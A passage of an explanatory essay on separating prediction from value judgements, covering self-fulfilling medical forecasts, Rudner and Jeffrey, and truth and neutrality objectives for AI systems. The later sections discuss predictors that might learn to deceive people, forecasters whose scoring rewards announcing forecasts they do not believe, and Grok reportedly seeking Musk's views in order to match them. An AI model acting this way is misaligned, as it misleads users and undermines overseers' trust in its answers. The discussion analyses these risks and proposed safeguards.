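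Retraining the model to restore its calibration would make things worse here. The new model would forecast 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep denying them radiotherapy, and the forecast would come true.

These results come from a deliberately simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital treated either everybody or nobody before adopting it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues did not document a hospital in which this happened, but they note that doctors use a real score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. In their simulations, a harmful policy sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1. In an earlier version of the paper, they recommend giving a model to a random subset of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. They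 add that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such models focuses mostly on predictive performance.

Medical records may never reveal that a forecast was wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies a scarce life-support treatment to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the treatment later improved enough to save some of these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would help, but it would leave less data on the patients whom doctors had given up on.

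A self-fulfilling forecast does not always make a patient worse off. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the record does not show whether the patient would have died anyway.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that science can't leave values to its users. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

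Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who act on it weigh the consequences. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of proof suits both. If the scientist reports a 99% chance that the batch is safe, a vet may use it and a paediatrician may refuse it.

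The proposal to separate prediction from decision is based on Jeffrey's idea. An insurer's technical premium corresponds to the scientist's probability, and its commercial premium to the decision. Gans makes the same separation in arguing for training models on calibrated probabilities and applying preferences later. Proposals to make AI safer by building systems that only predict and have no goals of their own also have this structure.

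Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so still had to decide whether the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a hypothesis about that confidence. Jeffrey seems right about a person's beliefs, but a model's probability depends on the target, score and data that somebody chose.

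Jeffrey's reply works quite well for the choice of target if the forecaster forecasts several outcomes. A hospital could receive forecasts of cost, emergency visits and chronic illness, then decide how much weight to give each. Someone must still decide which outcomes to measure, and hospitals record bills much more reliably than pain.

But leaving value judgments to the final decision may not correct a poor target. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw extra information about patients and made most of the enrolment decisions themselves. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have produced 26.9%.

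**The score.** Jeffrey's scientist already has probabilities to report. A developer with limited data must first choose between models such as A and B, and a sensible choice depends on whether errors about vans or errors about fires would do more damage. This is Rudner's point on a smaller scale. The developer can reduce the problem by publishing both forecasts or reporting how uncertain they are, and can often solve it by collecting more data.

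**The effect on the outcome.** If publishing a probability changes it, the forecaster can't report it first and leave the consequences to others. Zezulka and Genin (2025) reject two responses to this problem in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*. Forecasters could look for self-fulfilling predictions, but a hospital does not want its forecasts of death to come true. Or they could choose the predictions with the best consequences, but those predictions would depend on the forecasters' own values, so people with different values couldn't use them to settle a disagreement.

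Zezulka and Genin propose predicting the outcome under each available action instead. In the radiotherapy example, doctors would see that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without, while patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance either way. These figures don't depend on which patients the hospital treats.

Their main example is an employment office with too few places on its best training courses. Some policymakers want to give the places to people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think the places would be wasted on people at high risk. Others want to help those at highest risk first. A forecast of each person's risk can't settle this disagreement. But in earlier work with Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers stood to gain most from the best courses, although the office had been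 less likely to send them. Giving these workers priority did more to narrow the gap between men's and women's prospects, without raising long-term unemployment overall. Much of the apparent conflict of values came from predicting people's risk instead of how much the courses would help them.

This is the best available repair to Jeffrey's position. But no patient both receives radiotherapy and goes without it, so predicting the outcome of each option requires experiments or assumptions about cause and effect that an ordinary forecast does not. Someone also has to decide which actions and outcomes to consider.

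The repair also works better for a hospital than for the insurer's district. The insurer could announce that 4% of houses will suffer damage if investment continues and 15% if it stops, but each lender would still have to guess what the others will do, and the announcement might change those guesses. Zezulka and Genin limit their argument to predictions about individuals that affect those individuals' outcomes.

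### "Against Predictive Optimization" and the answers to it

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that systems that do this are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them.

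They illustrate the problem with a fictional state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But the model relies heavily on wealth and neighbourhood, so families move to improve their scores. Because accidents are rare, the developers had trained the model on speeding violations instead, and it predicts accidents less well than they expected. Teenagers who pass start to think they are safe drivers and take more risks, and those who fail don't know why they failed.

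Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization, and studied eight in detail. These included COMPAS, the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, and Velogica, a system for deciding whom to offer life insurance and at what price. They list seven flaws and report at least partial evidence of every flaw in every case. Three of the flaws concern targets, interventions and differences between groups. The other four are models that fail in new places, outcomes that nobody can predict well, decisions that people can't contest, and incentives to game the system.

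Wang and colleagues cite Epic's model for predicting sepsis. The company said the model had an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, but an outside study in 2021 measured 0.63. Wang and colleagues also cite a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each recipient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, which would have weakened the incentive for patients to look after their kidneys.

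Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives are also bad. Wang and colleagues describe how Johnson and Zhang compare predictive models with the fixed rules that governments use to hand out benefits. Legislators seldom say exactly what such a rule is for, rarely test whether it works, and rely on crude cut-offs such as a poverty line. Human judgement, the other alternative, is inconsistent and can be biased. Wang and colleagues call the analysis of rules insightful, but answer that governments could test their rules and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning.

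*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three co-authors, made a more concrete case for prediction, using bail decisions in New York City. It estimated that releasing defendants according to predicted risk could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates come from simulations, not an experiment, and the data measured crime only through official records. Still, gains of that size make it hard to treat the existing system as the safe default. A judge who decides by instinct can't observe unreported crimes either, and may be harder to audit.

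In another defence, Kleinberg and several colleagues argued in 2015 that some decisions require only a prediction. For example, whether to take an umbrella depends on the chance of rain, and taking one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem of this kind.

An insurer's estimate of its total claims comes close, however. The insurer has promised to pay certain losses and needs to know how large they will be, so the target is exactly what it cares about. The resemblance weakens once the insurer uses the estimate to set individual prices, because prices affect who buys cover, how much they buy and sometimes how they behave.

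It is reasonable to make developers show that a system helps, especially when its mistakes will harm other people. But applying that requirement only to prediction would give untested rules and unaided judges an undeserved advantage. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for a shift from isolated prediction tasks to the interventions that predictions inform, and the same approach could apply to every alternative. West Dakota could try its model in half of its counties and keep the age limit in the rest, then compare the number of crashes and the number of teenagers who can drive to work. The state would still have to decide how many extra crashes to accept for each extra driver.

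## Truth and neutrality as objectives for general AI systems, 2021 to 2026

A driving model like West Dakota's predicts one outcome. Users can ask a general AI system about anything, so its developers can't choose a target variable for each question in advance. Several researchers, companies and governments have proposed truth-telling as a broader objective. Their proposals rely on different claims of neutrality, and most leave some value judgements to people outside the system.

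### Truthful AI and its judges

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish a truthful system, whose statements are true, from an honest one, whose statements match its beliefs. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because outsiders can check a statement against the world without working out what the system believes. They also fear that a developer who rewards a false statement and checks only for honesty could end up with a system that believes the statement.

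Because no system can be right every time, "Truthful AI" (2021) proposes forbidding only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, and on the available evidence there is a 3% chance that they are not. An adjudicator who would accept a 3% chance of error about a film's release date might not accept it here, because a mistake could do more harm. Richard Rudner made the same point by comparing poisons with belt buckles. So although the question of whether the medicines interact has a neutral answer, deciding how much risk of error to accept requires a value judgement.

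Evans and colleagues have a sensible way to handle disputed questions, such as whether minimum wages raise unemployment. A system that flatly denied that they do would be negligent, but one that gave a tentative opinion and mentioned the disagreement would not. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Adjudicators then don't have to resolve the economic dispute, though they must still decide which questions are settled. Evans and colleagues mostly count a question as settled if its answer is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. In 1896 that test might have protected Hoffman's theory of race traits, if the adjudicators had counted only the experts whom insurers listened to. Evans and colleagues anticipate this kind of failure, warning that political interests could capture the adjudicators,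 and they want many rulings to stay provisional.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI is a design for a system that only predicts, unlike Truthful AI, which is a standard for judging any system's statements. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own and may pursue goals that nobody gave them. LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, works from the principle that understanding can be "disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds".

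Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how it would work. Software first sorts the training data. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something, so a flat-Earth website's claim about gravity becomes the fact that the website made the claim in 2025. The predictor then estimates how likely the claim itself is to be true, given all the data. For a statement y in a context x, it aims at

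Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the data and P₀ is the prior, the set of probabilities that the system starts from. Finally, a separate program decides whether to release an answer or take an action. It refuses if the predicted increase in the risk of a listed harm is above a threshold.

Developers must never reward the predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained this way is unlikely to be dangerous, and they prove, under stated assumptions, that

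chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. But nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because sustained deception needs many coordinated errors and nothing in training would push a predictor towards them.

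The design openly relies on a neutral specification. Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the data to be "purely epistemic inputs", meaning that nobody chose them to bring about a particular result. One prior they suggest favours explanations with short descriptions. Which descriptions are short depends on the language used, though the choice of language matters less as data accumulate.

The data are the bigger difficulty. Even data that nobody has rigged can omit important facts, as car insurers' records omitted mileage, and can contain little about people who rarely see a doctor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a given dataset contains enough information to recognise every hazard.

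The predictor can learn that a particular person called torture wrong without deciding whether torture is wrong, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it will converge on moral truth. They also don't claim that its use is neutral, since people have to list the harms and set the threshold for refusing. *AI Safety* (2026) fits Scientist AI into a wider system of checks. In its example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the system compares the predicted effects with safety thresholds that somebody set beforehand.

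### When the answer changes the event

Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world through its answers, as the insurer's damage forecast did in the district. Suppose depositors read forecasts of whether their bank will fail, and the chance of failure is 20% plus half of whatever chance the forecaster announces. Announcing 40% would be accurate, because the chance of failure would then be 40%, and the expected squared error would be 0.24. Announcing 0% would be wrong, because the chance of failure would then be 20%, but it would give the forecaster the best possible score, an expected squared error of 0.20.

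In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues showed that this problem is general. When forecasts influence outcomes, even a proper scoring rule usually rewards a forecaster for announcing something other than what it believes will happen after the announcement. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scoring rules that nearly remove the gap between announcement and belief, as long as the forecaster's influence is limited. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

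In 2017, Stuart Armstrong, who studies question-answering systems known as oracles, and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different fix. The operators erase some answers at random before anyone reads them, and score the system only on the erased answers. An erased answer can't influence depositors, so the system scores best by giving the bank's chance of failing when nobody has seen a forecast. Suppose that chance is 30%, but publishing the answer raises it to 35%. The system will still answer 30%. It no longer has a reason to manipulate anyone, but its answer leaves out the effect of publishing the forecast.

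Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. If several forecasts would each come true if announced, the separate program chooses between them using "explicit, audited criteria". In the insurer's district, that program would need a rule for choosing between 4% and 15%, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less damage.

### Truth-seeking as a company's aim and a government's rule

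Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of building an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible. In July 2025, users noticed that its model Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI said the model had looked for the company's or Musk's views to match them, and it changed the model's instructions. The aim of truth-seeking assumes that there is a neutral answer to find, and it gives developers little guidance about which sources a model should consult when informed people disagree.

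That same month, President Trump limited federal agencies to buying large language models developed in line with two principles, set out in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, says they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

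The complaint behind the order is partly about ordinary accuracy, and one of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The second principle is harder to apply, because someone must first decide what counts as dogma. The order's definition of DEI covers both distorting facts about race and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

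Suppose a federal health worker asks a model why a hospital's risk score ranked Black patients below equally sick white ones. The model can truthfully answer that the health system had spent less on the Black patients. Some researchers would call this spending gap systemic racism. A vendor can't tell from the order whether using that term would count as reporting a finding or promoting a dogma.

The order also contains a more workable rule, which lets developers build in ideological judgements that users ask for or can readily see. Vendors can comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results, so they don't have to find a neutral specification.

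That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to tell agencies how to apply the order. The guidance also relies heavily on disclosure. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for bias test results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

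Contractors objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause based on the principles. One coalition wrote that some contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then dropped most references to the principles from the clause. The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test models for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.

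The Pentagon kept both principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that it sent its buyers a memo, dated 20 October, telling them that compliance was mandatory and giving them contract templates.

The government has also proposed a standard of accuracy for AI that consumers use. The December 2025 order on state AI laws told the FTC to write a policy on the subject (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 31 July, treats steering a model towards an undisclosed aim as deceptive. The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems "to produce truthful and accurate outputs" (quoted by the law firm Reed Smith).

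Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not decide what is true. A third law firm, ZwillGen, argues in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means for AI systems. The hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied supports ZwillGen's objection, since a developer who changed the score to predict illness instead of cost would not have suppressed accuracy.

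### Scoring political even-handedness

OMB suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics as one kind of evidence. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, such as to explain why the Democrats' or the Republicans' approach to health care is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the grader, scored whether each model helped both sides equally well and, separately, how often it mentioned opposing views and how often it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

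OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An OpenAI model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the company's earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed political bias.

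Newer models have replaced these, so the tests are now more interesting than the scores. In both cases the developer chose the topics, the faults to look for and the grader. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing its test and repeating the grading with GPT-5, a competitor's model, which produced similar results. This is good evidence that the original grader didn't favour its own maker, but changing the grader can't show whether the 150 topics were the right ones.

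A test of even-handedness can also conflict with truth if the grader counts how often the model agrees with each side. Suppose supporters of each of two parties often make ten factual claims, and eight of the first party's claims are true but only five of the second's. An accurate model will agree with eight claims from the first party and five from the second. To agree with equal numbers, it would have to get at least three claims wrong. Car insurers face the same conflict between calibration and independence when men and women differ in cost. Both companies' tests, however, mainly compare how the model treats each side and don't require equal agreement. A model can be equally thorough and polite to both sides without saying anything false.

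### Forecasting contests and the choice of questions

Forecasting contests need fewer human judges, because events determine the correct answers. AI systems now do very well in them, and in September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points.

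This is strong evidence of accuracy on the questions the organisers chose. They need questions that will have clear answers fairly soon, which rules out much of what a government or a hospital wants to know.

The organisers' judgement about which questions are worth asking can also change which bot wins, even if every question has a neutral answer. Suppose one bot has an average squared error of 0.10 on questions about markets and 0.20 on questions about epidemics, while another has 0.12 on both. If 90% of the questions are about markets and the rest are about epidemics, the first bot wins, with an average error of 0.11 against 0.12. If half are about epidemics, the first bot's average error rises to 0.15 and it loses.

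### Writing the objective for a follow-up call

The disputes over insurance suggest what a developer should write down in place of "predict accurately". Suppose a hospital sends home 1,000 patients a month, its nurses have time to phone 200 of them, and it wants a model to rank the patients. A careful objective might read:

> Rank every patient we send home by how much a nurse's call would reduce the chance of an unplanned return to any hospital within 30 days, or of death. Count one death as 50 returns. Use medical records and living arrangements. Use race and language only to check the results. Each month, skip 20 of the top 200 patients at random and call 20 others at random instead. A committee of clinicians and patients may change any of this, and must publish its reasons.

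The target is the effect of a call rather than the risk of returning, as Zezulka and Genin would recommend. Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much harm can result from choosing a target for convenience. The last column of the table assumes that all 200 calls go to one group.

| Patients | Number | Return without a call | Return with a call | Returns that 200 calls prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
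| Frail, in nursing homes | 200 | 40% | 38% | 4 |
| Living alone, with new medicines | 200 | 25% | 15% | 20 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 5% | 4% | 2 |

Ranking people by a perfect forecast of who will return would direct every call to the nursing homes and prevent 4 returns a month, while ranking them by the effect of a call would prevent 20.

The words "every patient" and "any hospital" define the population and the records. Barry and Charpentier's warning about data that nobody collects applies here. If the hospital records only returns to its own wards, patients who go elsewhere will look healthy. If it trains the model only on patients nurses have reached by phone, the model will learn little about patients without phones, who may need a visit instead.

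Which facts a model should be allowed to use depends on what happens to the people it ranks highly. Kiviat found that lawmakers disliked letting insurers charge people more for being poor or unlucky. The hospital gives highly ranked patients help, so there is much less reason to object to its model considering whether a patient lives alone. Race is a harder case. Prince and Schwarcz explain how a model can rebuild a missing trait from proxies, and Baumann and Loi found that leaving a trait out can make prices systematically wrong for a group. The hospital can detect both problems by keeping race data to check the model, but it then has to correct them with better measures of health, which may not fully work.

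Someone must also weigh errors against each other, much as Thomas had to choose loss coverage as his goal. Suppose 1,000 calls to frail patients prevent 20 returns and one death, while 1,000 calls to patients living alone prevent 100 returns and no deaths. If a death counts as 50 returns, the totals are 70 and 100, so patients living alone come first. If a death counts as more than 80 returns, frail patients come first, even though the estimates haven't changed.

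The patients whom the model ranks too low bear most of its errors, but even an accurate ranking can burden people. Suppose a call reduces the chance of return by 10 percentage points for patients who speak the nurses' language, but by only 3 for those who don't, because the hospital has no interpreter. An accurate model will rank the second group lower. Hellman's argument about compounding injustice gives a reason to object if these patients already get worse care because of past wrongs. They would be helped by an interpreter, not by more accurate predictions. The hospital will notice the problem only if it compares the rankings of patients who speak different languages.

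The calls also change the records the hospital will use to train its next model, a problem that Fröhlich and Williamson noted with premiums. If nurses phone everyone in the second group, new records will show a return rate of 15% but not what the rate would have been without calls. The 20 random swaps solve this but lead to nearly two extra returns a month. After a year, the hospital would have records on 240 patients from the top group who got no call, enough to distinguish a benefit of 10 percentage points from no benefit. It would have too few calls in the other groups to measure benefits of one or two points.

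In *Manhart* the Supreme Court left fairness between groups to the legislature. Although a hospital can't refer decisions about its call list to Congress, it can stop whoever retrains the model from changing 50 to 100 without telling anyone. Daniels criticised insurers for using information only when it was profitable, and that kind of selectivity is easier to spot when a committee publishes its reasons.

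### The case for keeping values out of the predictor

Many defenders of accuracy would object that explicit values make a model easier to manipulate. A manager who wanted to save money on frail patients could lower the weight on deaths and present the new ranking as a forecast. Outsiders can check a predicted return rate against the number of patients who come back, but they have no record against which to check the claim that a death is as bad as 50 returns. Bengio and colleagues see a greater danger, because a predictor rewarded for its effects on the world might learn to deceive people to produce those effects.

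This is a good argument for putting the value judgments in a formula separate from the model. The hospital can train its model only to estimate each patient's chances of return and death, with and without a call, and then apply the weight of 50 in a formula short enough for anyone to read. If the committee changes the weight, the estimates stay the same and auditors can keep checking them, as they can with an insurer's technical premium.

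It is a weaker argument for leaving the values unstated, because the hospital still has to choose which outcomes to estimate, and an audit of accuracy covers only those outcomes. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed that audit, and so would the insurer that forecast 15% damage every year.

Accuracy is also not always easy to audit. The hospital can check its estimates of the effect of calls only by comparing similar patients. The random swaps make that comparison possible, and the committee has to decide whether the comparison is worth two extra returns a month.
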